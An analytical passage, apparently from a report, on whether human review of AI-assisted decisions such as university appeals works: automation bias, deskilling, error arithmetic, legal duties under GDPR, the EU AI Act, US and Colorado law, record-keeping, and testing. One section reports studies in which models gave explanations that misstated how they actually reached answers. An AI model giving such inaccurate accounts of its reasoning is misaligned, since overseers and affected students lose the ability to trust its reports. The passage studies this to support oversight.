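People can also sway a model by including an opinion in the prompt, as happened with the AI judges described earlier. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the concern that a doctor's suggested diagnosis can come back in the model's output as though it were independent analysis.

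### Lower felt responsibility

People may also feel less responsible for a result they did not produce themselves. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested a version of this in experiments published in *Nature* in September 2025. Participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting. Only 12–16% were honest when they just set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them profit from a lie without having to spell it out.

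In other experiments in the series, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language to either a person or a language model. They did not consistently request more cheating from the models than from people. But the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than people did, and safeguards in the prompt usually reduced but did not eliminate this.

The participants in these experiments were giving instructions for money, whereas a salaried appeals officer is checking a draft, so the results provide little direct evidence about review. They are more relevant to whoever writes the office's standing prompt. A manager with a backlog would probably not tell an officer to dismiss borderline appeals, but might well write a prompt that asks for "efficient resolution". The chatbot could then recommend dismissing those appeals without anyone having told it to. The officer who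 signs the dismissal did not write the reasons, and the manager did not decide the case, so both may feel less responsible for it, regardless of who is legally answerable.

### The MIT report on "cognitive surrender"

In August 2026 a committee on teaching at MIT (2026) warned that a right answer from a chatbot can create an illusion of learning. It added that chatbots can trigger "cognitive surrender", in which students fall back on AI at the first hint of struggle. The Straits Times' *An MIT report warns AI is causing ‘cognitive surrender’* (2026) made the second claim stronger, reporting the committee as saying that AI "is triggering" cognitive surrender.

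The committee's survey asked about AI use and attitudes but did not measure cognitive surrender itself. It drew 1,632 responses, a rate of 12%. Respondents broadly felt that AI made them more productive and that they were becoming more dependent on it. Students told the committee that they were most tempted to hand over their thinking when they feared missing a deadline. An officer with a queue of work would probably feel similar pressure. The committee's report cites a single paper for the term "cognitive surrender", *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026).

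Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 of 359 people worked alone and the rest could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

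| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Participants opened the chatbot on about half the puzzles. When they opened it and it gave a wrong answer, they followed that answer four times out of five. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), although it was wrong about half the time.

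The four-in-five figure overstates the harm, because some of the people who followed the chatbot's wrong answer would have given it anyway. It was the tempting answer, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot made no difference to people who never opened it, accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points among those who did.

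The table could also support using the chatbot. If the chatbot were wrong half the time, people would average about 51%, better than they did alone. At these rates, access improves people's average score when the chatbot is right on more than about 36% of puzzles. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be sensible, but they object that people may not know when they have done so.

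Their second experiment, with 485 people, gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made answers less accurate, but people followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which time pressure seemed to increase over-reliance, so it is not settled whether a queue makes reviewers accept more wrong output.

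None of these participants was a professional working from a case file. A trained officer knows more about appeals than they knew about puzzles, and is accountable for the result. But an officer cannot work out the right answer to an appeal in a minute, as a careful person can with the bat-and-ball puzzle.

### Loss of skill over time

Reviewers can catch errors only if they can do the work themselves, and people who stop doing the work may get worse at it. The evidence that institutions cite most often comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed there without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients.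 In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it.

The study does not establish that the doctors lost skill, though a drop of a fifth within months would be alarming if they had. It was observational. The researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. The AI marked suspicious spots on a live video image and did not involve a language model. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a marker may lose a habit of looking, which is not obviously the same as losing the ability to weigh evidence.

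*AI 쓰다 스스로 생각 안 해"⋯MIT, '인지적 항복' 경고* (정, 2026) reports a study of about 26,000 Chinese secondary pupils whose homework scores rose by 18% after they used AI, while their scores in exams without it fell by 20%. These pupils may never have learned to do the work themselves. New staff in an appeals office face a similar problem. An officer with fifteen years of casework may remain a good reviewer for some time, but a recruit who has only ever read AI drafts has had little practice at finding what a file contains.

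### How many errors get through

The effect of review on the final decisions can be put in one line:

wrong analyses that reach a decision = files × model's error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose a university handles 1,200 appeals, the model gets 5% of them wrong, and officers catch 60% of its errors. The model produces 60 wrong analyses, of which officers catch 36 and miss 24.

An error rate of 2%, or 24 wrong decisions in 1,200, means little until somebody compares it with the error rate of officers working alone. Delegation has halved the number of errors if officers who read every file themselves get 4% wrong (48 decisions), but doubled it if they get 1% wrong (12 decisions). People who object to the 24 errors without making this comparison are assuming that officers working alone would make none.

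Few offices know their error rate, but they can find a minimum by having two officers independently answer the same factual question about 200 closed files, such as whether the student reported an illness in time. Wherever the officers disagree, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 20 files, or 10%, their average error rate is at least 5%, and it is higher if they sometimes make the same mistake.

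The result also changes with the assumptions:

| | Model's error rate | Share caught | Wrong analyses getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 60% | 24 |
| Officers reject wrong drafts as rarely as the puzzle-solvers did | 5% | 20% | 48 |
| Better model, same officers | 1% | 60% | 5 |
| Better model, officers who have mostly stopped checking | 1% | 10% | 11 |

The last row is probably where things are heading. Models are improving, and officers who seldom find a mistake have less reason to look for one. Fewer students would then suffer from an error than in the starting case, but the officers would catch only about one error in every 1,200 files. The university could fairly argue that its system works well, but little of that would be due to the human review.

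The formula leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. If officers also wrongly overturn 1% of the model's 1,140 correct analyses, they add 11 errors to the 24. The formula also counts all errors equally, so the total could fall while one group, such as students who send handwritten letters, ends up worse off.

### Changes to review that researchers have tested

The obvious way to counter anchoring is to ask reviewers to form a view before they see the model's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that forced people to think, for instance by having them decide first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people liked them less, and they mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

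The benefit of deciding before seeing the model's answer is harder to see among professionals. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to get a model's opinion before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored about 85% and those who saw it second about 82%, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant, and *AI Consilium* notes that neither arrangement clearly beat the model alone. This was a weak test of whether deciding first protects against bad advice, because it should help mostly when the model is wrong. But the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all committed to an answer before seeing the model's, and they still gave up their own answer about a third of the time when they were right and the model was wrong.

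Some older evidence supports requiring written reasons. In a flight simulation published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues told some students that they would have to justify their accuracy or overall performance, and these students made fewer automation errors than students who did not expect to be held to account. Students who expected to justify other parts of the task, such as their response time, did not make fewer errors. An office should therefore not expect an officer to check more because it monitors how many appeals the officer closes each week. Also, if a chatbot writes the reasons, the requirement no longer makes anyone think about the file.

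Showing the model's uncertainty can help too. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions using an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more answers right, although they still followed some of its errors. Less personal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version designed for doctors, which states the model's usual accuracy and colour-codes its confidence in each case. Such displays depend on the confidence being informative, which it was not in the Department for Transport's consultation tool.

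Explaining an AI's output may not help reviewers catch its errors. In a 2023 trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with the help of an image-reading AI. Advice from a deliberately biased version cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, from 73%. Adding pictures that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on reduced the loss to 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance, even though some of the pictures highlighted irrelevant parts.

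Planted errors are wrong drafts that the office inserts to see whether reviewers catch them. The idea draws on research into visual search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in images like those from a baggage scanner. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of a good model's output also see few errors, so the share they catch may fall as the model improves. In later work, the same group reduced the misses by mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback.

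In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants received a small payment for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They still followed wrong advice more often than not, but they rejected it 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Because the same participants received both payment and feedback, the experiment cannot show which one mattered.

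An appeals office cannot normally give feedback like this, because it rarely learns that a particular decision was wrong. It can do so for errors it plants, because it knows the right answer in advance. The office could remove the email on page 63 from one draft in twenty, tell the officer the same day whether she noticed, and use the results to estimate the share of errors caught. The evidence for this approach comes from baggage images and puzzles rather than casework, and the office would have to ensure that no planted draft reached a student.

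## Who is legally answerable for an AI-assisted decision

If the officer signs the chatbot's draft and the student challenges the dismissal, a court or ombudsman will probably start with public law, which governs how public bodies use their powers. Judges developed its rules for human decision-makers. The rules vary between countries, and private universities often answer to students under contract instead. But courts in most legal systems expect the official who holds a power to exercise it personally, consider the relevant facts, give reasons and hear the person affected.

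### Duties that predate AI

In 1970 an English court quashed a housing minister's refusal to let a company dig for gravel. The minister had a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected, so the decision was really made by a colleague to whom Parliament had not given that power. An office that dismisses every appeal a chatbot labels "weak" makes the same mistake. Officials may take advice, and civil servants may act in a minister's name, but that second rule does not cover chatbots. A person has to make the decision unless Parliament has authorised a computer to make it, as it did for British social security in 1998.

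Courts have accepted chatbots as aids when a person still made the decision. In 2023 a Colombian judge quoted ChatGPT's answers in a ruling about an autistic child's medical costs. Colombia's Constitutional Court held in 2024 that this had not violated due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before turning to ChatGPT. It added that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning. In 2025 a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents in a procedural dispute. He treated the summaries as a first draft, checked them, and weighed the arguments himself.

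Requiring a human decision can also hurt the person the requirement is meant to protect. An Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his debt if he paid about A$839,000 by a set date. He paid, and the tax office then demanded the interest. In 2018 a federal appeals court sided with the tax office because no official had made up their mind to waive the interest, so there was no decision to enforce. By the same reasoning, a student who receives a chatbot's letter allowing an appeal might not be able to rely on it if nobody at the university had considered the case.

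The duty to consider relevant facts applies most directly to summaries. In 1986 Australia's High Court reviewed a minister's decision to grant land to an Aboriginal trust. A mining company had written to the government to correct an earlier account of what the grant would cost it, but the department's briefing left this out. The court held that ministers may rely on summaries, but that this minister had failed to consider something he was required to consider, even though he did not know about it. If a chatbot's summary omits the email on page 63, the officer is in the same position, and reading the summary carefully is no defence. English courts give officials more freedom to choose what to consider, but the central question in this appeal is whether the student reported the illness in time.

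The student still has to prove the omission. In 2023 an applicant who had been refused a Canadian work permit complained about Chinook, software that sets out applicants' details for visa officers. The Federal Court replied that an officer had made the decision, and that the test was whether the decision was reasonable, with or without AI. That test is sensible if the court can see what the officer relied on, but a student who has only the dismissal letter may not know that a summary existed.

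An officer can lawfully adopt reasons that somebody else wrote, as judges do with their clerks' drafts. This becomes a problem when the draft describes work that nobody did. A chatbot may well write that "the university has carefully considered the medical evidence" when no one has opened the doctor's letter.

A fair hearing lets the student respond to the material against her. If the chatbot searched the web, or a colleague's earlier label went into the prompt, the officer may have relied on something the student never saw. The student ombudsman upheld a complaint about a detector score on similar grounds. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1936 that "the one who decides must hear", but allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence first. A chatbot can plausibly do that sifting, but only if the officer then considers the evidence and the student's argument.

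### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Losing a university place would almost certainly qualify. The law makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. It further restricts the use of health data in such decisions.

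A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs it. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court considered the claims of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score for her. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the woman, and the lender could not have explained it.

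A chatbot's "weak" label could count as a decision in the same way. The court did not say how strong the reliance must be, and the rate of agreement alone would not settle it. If officers dismiss 97% of the appeals labelled "weak", they may be deferring to the label, or the label may usually be right. The university would need evidence that they decided the appeals from the files. The ruling is harder to apply to a summary, because a summary doesn't rate the student's case. Leaving an email out of a summary would therefore probably fall outside Article 22, although the older duty to consider relevant facts still covers it.

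In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed a trade secret, a regulator or court had to see the information and weigh the competing interests.

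Nobody can easily state the principles a language model applied to a particular appeal. But a university could run the file through the model many times with and without a particular fact, such as the date the student reported her illness, and tell her how often the recommendation changed.

The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a package on data and cybersecurity. The package is still in negotiation, and the law firm Freshfields expected agreement in the first half of 2027.

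Britain has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement", provided they tell the person, hear any objections, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use health data and other special categories, so a British university could more easily automate a request for a deadline extension over a broken laptop than an appeal with a doctor's letter. Data protection law also doesn't give officials the power to hand over a decision that public law requires a person to make.

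### The EU's AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act regulates systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes admitting students, evaluating what they have learned, judging what level of education they can enter, and watching for cheating during tests. It also includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, and some uses in policing, asylum and the courts. A chatbot that marks exams would clearly be on the list, but an AI detector for coursework is borderline because the Act refers to cheating during tests. The Act exempts systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. A university would probably try to claim that exemption for appeal summaries.

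An institution that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the people affected. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it.

A university that uses a general chatbot for such work may take on much heavier duties. If it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, the Act treats the university as the provider, responsible for risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system meets the rules. A university that builds a marking service on ChatGPT could well become a provider this way. It is less clear whether a lecturer pasting in a few essays would have the same effect.

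These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them that summer because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in education and access to essential services. Systems of a type already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers revise chatbots often, so a chatbot's exemption may not last long.

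The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions. This right probably has little practical effect before December 2027, because the classification of high-risk systems has been postponed, even though the article that creates the right has not.

The duty to train staff is already in force, though an amendment has weakened it. Institutions must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level. For now, a student in the EU who challenges an AI-assisted dismissal must rely mainly on the GDPR and national public law.

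### Due process and federal guidance in the United States

The US Constitution bars public universities, but not private ones, from taking away a protected interest without due process. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of error, how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. Students accused of misconduct can usually expect notice and a chance to respond. Courts require less for academic judgements. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a medical student's dismissal without a formal hearing because the decision had been careful and deliberate.

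In 1985 the US Supreme Court said judges may overturn an academic decision only if it departs so far from accepted norms as to show that the person responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". A dean who signs chatbot drafts without reading them would find it hard to argue that courts should defer to those decisions. A university could argue that its professors exercised judgement by choosing the model, testing it and reviewing its work, but courts have not yet settled how much of that would count.

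Secrecy can be a legal problem in itself. In 2017 a federal judge let Houston schoolteachers pursue a due process claim over performance scores that a private company had calculated with a secret formula. The teachers could lose their jobs over the scores but had no meaningful way to check them.

Federal agencies have their own guidance in M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, among other things. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, and offer people human review and an appeal where appropriate. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that agencies had listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. The memorandum does not bind state universities,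 and an agency can treat an AI summary as less than a principal basis for a decision.

### Colorado's law

Colorado set a lower threshold in *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions about education, jobs, housing and essential government services, among others. It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act*, legislators dropped the earlier act's duty of reasonable care and its requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

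An institution must give notice before it uses automated technology that "materially influences" such a decision. If the decision goes against somebody, the institution has 30 days to explain the technology's role in plain language. The affected person can then ask for the data to be corrected and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", for a human to review the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the result, and must consider the available primary evidence rather than default to the system's output.

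Technology materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or recommending. A "weak" label or a recommendation to dismiss would usually meet that test. But the law excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. The exclusion makes practical sense, since an office would otherwise have to send notices about every summary. However, it also seems to cover a summary that omits the email on page 63, and that omission could decide the appeal as surely as a bad score.

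The attorney general has to write detailed rules. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed presuming that a score or recommendation had influenced a decision if the official saw it before deciding and the result agreed with it. In one version, the institution could rebut this by showing that the official had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. In a looser version, it could show that a competent official with authority had independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the result. A busy office could satisfy the looser version more easily, but an official who sees the output before reading the file may already be biased towards it.

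By comparison, California's rules, which take effect the same day, cover only technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. They also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, while Colorado's law has no size limit and covers nonprofits.

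The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required the person reviewing a decision to be, whenever feasible, someone other than the original decision-maker or their subordinate. The reviewer could not use automated decision-making technology to help with the review. The person affected by the decision would get an answer within 45 days, with reasons specific to the evidence. The department revised the draft in October and has until 1 January to adopt final rules.

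The Colorado law may change less at universities than this suggests, because those subject to the federal student records law can use their existing procedures for records and appeals, as long as students have a reasonable way to seek corrections and reconsideration. The Colorado law covers persons "doing business in Colorado", an awkward description of a public body, but the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) expects state agencies to have to comply.

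Students cannot sue under the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, institutions generally get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act. In April 2026 a federal court ordered the attorney general not to begin enforcement until the rules are complete and the court has ruled in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" gave businesses nothing firm to plan around, and asked for at least twelve more months. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

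### Canada's assessment before use

Colorado's main protections begin after a decision has gone against someone, but Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies earlier. Since 2019 it has required departments to complete a public questionnaire before they use a system to make or support an administrative decision. The answers place the system on one of four levels, based on how serious and reversible its effects could be. Requirements for expert review, explanation and human involvement become stricter at higher levels, and a person must make the final decision at the top two.

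A department therefore has to consider the risk while it can still choose another tool. But the directive binds federal departments rather than universities, and it depends on departments admitting that their tools support decisions. The immigration department maintained that Chinook fell outside the directive because it only organises and displays information. As in Colorado, a tool that only presents the file can fall outside the rules, even though officials may base their decisions on what it shows them.

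### Who deserves the blame, and who gets it

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control or foresee. Neither the maker nor the user can predict what a learning machine will do in a particular case, so when it does harm, there may be nobody it is fair to blame. The chatbot's developers never saw the student's file, and the officer did not know that the summary would omit page 63.

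The officer and the managers knew, or should have known, that some summaries would omit something. People can be at fault for relying on an unpredictable tool without checking its output, just as a driver can be at fault for trusting brakes that sometimes fail. Matthias's argument is stronger if the university tested the model, gave officers time to read the files, and still missed a rare error. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the student is still entitled to a correct decision.

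The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite outcome, in which the nearest human operator is blamed for a failure they had little control over. In a 2019 paper she called this a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One of her examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after iced-over sensors caused the autopilot to disconnect, suddenly returning control to the pilots. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors more than on a system that had left them little practice at flying by hand.

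An officer who gets five minutes per draft and signs under the words "a person makes every decision" is in a similar position. Results so far are mixed. South Africa suspended officials over invented references, but in Birmingham the police watchdog is investigating the former chief constable as well as the employee who ran the searches.

Courts and regulators tend to hold the institution answerable. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after his flight, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The judge in the humanities grants case likewise refused to let the government blame ChatGPT.

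These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Matthias asked who deserves blame, Elish asked who ends up with it, and the tribunal decided who had to pay. Holding the institution liable gives the student somebody to pursue, but a university could still settle her case and then discipline the officer or leave the prompt unchanged. To prevent that, somebody has to be able to find out who chose the tool, who wrote its instructions and who set the workload.

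The university probably can't pass much of the liability to the chatbot's provider. Contracts commonly limit the provider's liability. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a lost place on a course.

### What makes a decision reviewable

To work out what went wrong in the appeal, a reviewer needs records from the time of the decision:

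| Record | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including standing instructions | Whether the request suggested an answer |
| The files, and the passages the software passed to the model | Whether the email on page 63 reached the model |
| The exact model version, date and settings | Whether a known fault or an update affected the case |
| The complete output | What the officer saw, and what it left out |
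| The officer's changes | Which of the model's findings the officer corrected |
| The officer's own reasons, with a name and times | Whether the officer considered the evidence, and when |

The university has to save the output, because running the prompt again may produce a different answer, and the provider may have retired the model. It also needs the officer's reasons, even if the officer changed nothing, because an unedited draft could mean that the officer read the whole file and agreed, or signed it without checking.

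Colorado's August draft would have required a similar record for each human review, including the reviewer's training, the evidence available and a written justification. The state's law requires institutions to keep compliance records for three years after a decision. The EU's six-month minimum for logs looks short beside that, and English students have a year to take a complaint to the ombudsman. But a fuller record creates another copy of the student's medical history for the university to protect.

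Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for American agencies, to document the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of each AI system they use. A significant change to the model could require a new public process, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. One evaluation could then support thousands of decisions, which would be much cheaper than re-examining the model in every lawsuit. But a system can pass an audit and still omit one student's email, so the dossier can't replace the record of her case.

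### Why the model's later explanation is not a record

If the university has kept no records and reopens the chat to ask why the model recommended dismissing an appeal, the model will generate a plausible explanation from the saved conversation. The explanation will usually be clear, but the model does not look up a stored account of what caused its earlier answer. In a new chat, it may not even have the earlier prompt.

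A model's explanation can be wrong even when the model produces it with the answer. In 2023 researchers led by Miles Turpin gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" for new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its explanation described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Newer models may produce more accurate explanations, but a university hearing an appeal can't verify the explanation given in that case.

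Courts already distrust explanations first given after a decision is challenged. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that American agencies must give the true reasons for their actions, not plausible justifications made up later. In 1995 an English court refused to let Westminster council defend a decision about a homeless family by giving reasons different from those in its letter.

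People also rationalise, and an officer's written reasons may leave out what really decided the case. But the officer writes them before the student challenges the decision and can be disciplined for making them up, and the student can check them against the file. If the officer wrote that the student never told the department about her illness, the email on page 63 proves that reason wrong. A university that relies on the chatbot's later account can ask the chatbot again and get a different reason.

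## Designing and testing oversight

A full record lets somebody find out why an appeal went wrong, but only after the student has lost it. Other controls act earlier. Suppose a university's appeals office handles 1,200 appeals a year and wants a chatbot to summarise each ninety-page file so that officers no longer have to read it in full. The office's first control is choosing which tasks to hand over.

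### Which tasks to delegate

In making that choice, it helps to ask how much harm an error could do, whether the office could undo it, whether anybody can check the answer, and whether the student could contest it.

| Task | Harm from an error | Can the office undo it? | Can somebody check it? | Can the student contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter confirming receipt | Slight | Yes | In seconds | Yes |
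| List the documents and dates, with page numbers | Serious if one is missing | Yes, before the decision | Entries easily, omissions only by reading the file | If she sees the list |
| Summarise the file | Serious | Yes, before the decision | The same | If she sees the summary |
| Label the appeal weak or strong | Serious | Yes, before the decision | Only against officers, who may disagree | If she learns of the label |
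| Decide the appeal | She may lose her place | Partly, since nobody can give back a lost year | Only against officers, who may disagree | Yes, by a challenge |

The office can delegate the letter at once. It should keep the label and the decision, because it has no agreed answers to test them against. The list and the summary are harder to decide on, because an error in either could lead to a student losing her place. But an officer who reads the file can check whether it contains an email about illness, so the office can at least measure how often the chatbot gets this wrong.

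The severity of possible errors can't by itself settle whether to delegate a task to AI. A missed cancer is about as serious as an error gets, yet Swedish researchers gave AI part of the work of breast screening. But they did so in a trial, and they could find out later which women had cancer.

A list of permitted tasks won't stop an officer from typing "Should this appeal succeed?" into a tool approved for summaries. The office can prevent this by replacing the open chat window with a button that runs one fixed prompt.

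### Approving a tool or banning it

The approval process can identify a contract that lets the provider train on files, a product that changes models without notice, or software that skips unreadable pages without warning, but it can't show how well the tool will summarise this university's appeals.

Public tests help to reject bad tools. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes one for AI agents in public services, including a scenario with an admissions adviser. The main near-term risk it found was work left undone and documents that contradict the records. The test measures how often each failure occurs, and the institution sets the pass mark, so a good result is a reason to continue testing.

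The office could also ban chatbots, as Eindhoven did. The usual objection is that staff will keep using them through personal accounts. In a 2024 survey of 6,000 office workers by Software AG, which sells business software, about half used AI tools their employer had not provided, and 46% said they would continue even if the employer banned them. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but the Danish regulator's breach reports include staff who used forbidden tools. Nobody seems to have compared similar offices with and without a ban, which would be difficult because private use leaves little trace.

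An approved tool reduces unauthorised disclosure but may increase AI's influence on officers' judgement. Suppose that under a ban, officers put 240 of the 1,200 files into personal chatbot accounts. With an approved tool, that number drops to 60, but officers use the approved tool on another 840 files. Unauthorised disclosures fall by three-quarters, while the number of appeals in which AI has shaped the officer's view rises from 240 to 900. Supplying a tool is therefore a good way to protect confidentiality, but it makes testing more urgent.

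Approval of a chatbot can also become outdated quickly. AlgorithmWatch reports that Redbox, a chatbot the British government built for its officials, had more than 6,000 users in summer 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot for free. Those departments would have learned little about Copilot from any tests of Redbox.

### Testing summaries on closed files

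The office can test the chatbot on appeals the office has already decided, if the law allows it to use those files this way. It picks 300 at random and removes the decision letters, which would reveal the outcome. The chatbot summarises each file. An officer who has not seen the summary reads the same file and lists the facts that could decide the appeal. A second officer compares the list with the summary and checks the file wherever they differ, because the first officer may have missed something. An omission or false statement in the summary counts as a serious error if it could change the result.

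Testing the AI's summaries alone does not test the officers who use them. An institution can test both by having some officers decide the test appeals from the file alone and others from the file with a summary. A panel then grades the decisions without knowing which officers had a summary. *READY or Not* (2026) recommends evaluating people and AI together in this way and reporting three results: how reliable the combination is, how much work the oversight takes, and what it costs to run.

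Suppose the 300 summaries contain no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the office therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1%, or 12 bad summaries a year. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n after n cases with no errors. To bring this upper limit down to 0.1%, the office would need 3,000 summaries with no serious error, or two and a half years of appeals. A single serious error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or 19 bad summaries a year.

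The limit is much higher for small groups. If 45 of the 300 files belong to students who sent handwritten or photographed evidence, and the office finds no errors in those 45, the true error rate for these students could still be almost 7%. If they bring 180 appeals a year, all 12 of the possible bad summaries could be theirs. The office should therefore report results separately for these students, for those who write in a second language and for those with disabilities, and draw extra old files from each group. It would need about 300 files from each group to lower every group's limit to 1%.

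One accuracy figure can also hide unstable results. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in details such as the examples in the prompt, matched human labels on 68.2% to 70.3% of questions. But at least two set-ups disagreed on 24.3% of the questions, so a manager who saw only the accuracy figures would wrongly treat the set-ups as interchangeable. Even when Yorke ran one set-up five times unchanged, 5.4% of questions got more than one label.

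As with the essay-marking models, agreement did not prove accuracy. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups agreed on a label that differed from the human one. Yorke also found that keeping only the questions on which all eight agreed raised one set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. An appeals office could make its tool look more accurate in the same way by leaving out illegible scans.

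### When the model changes

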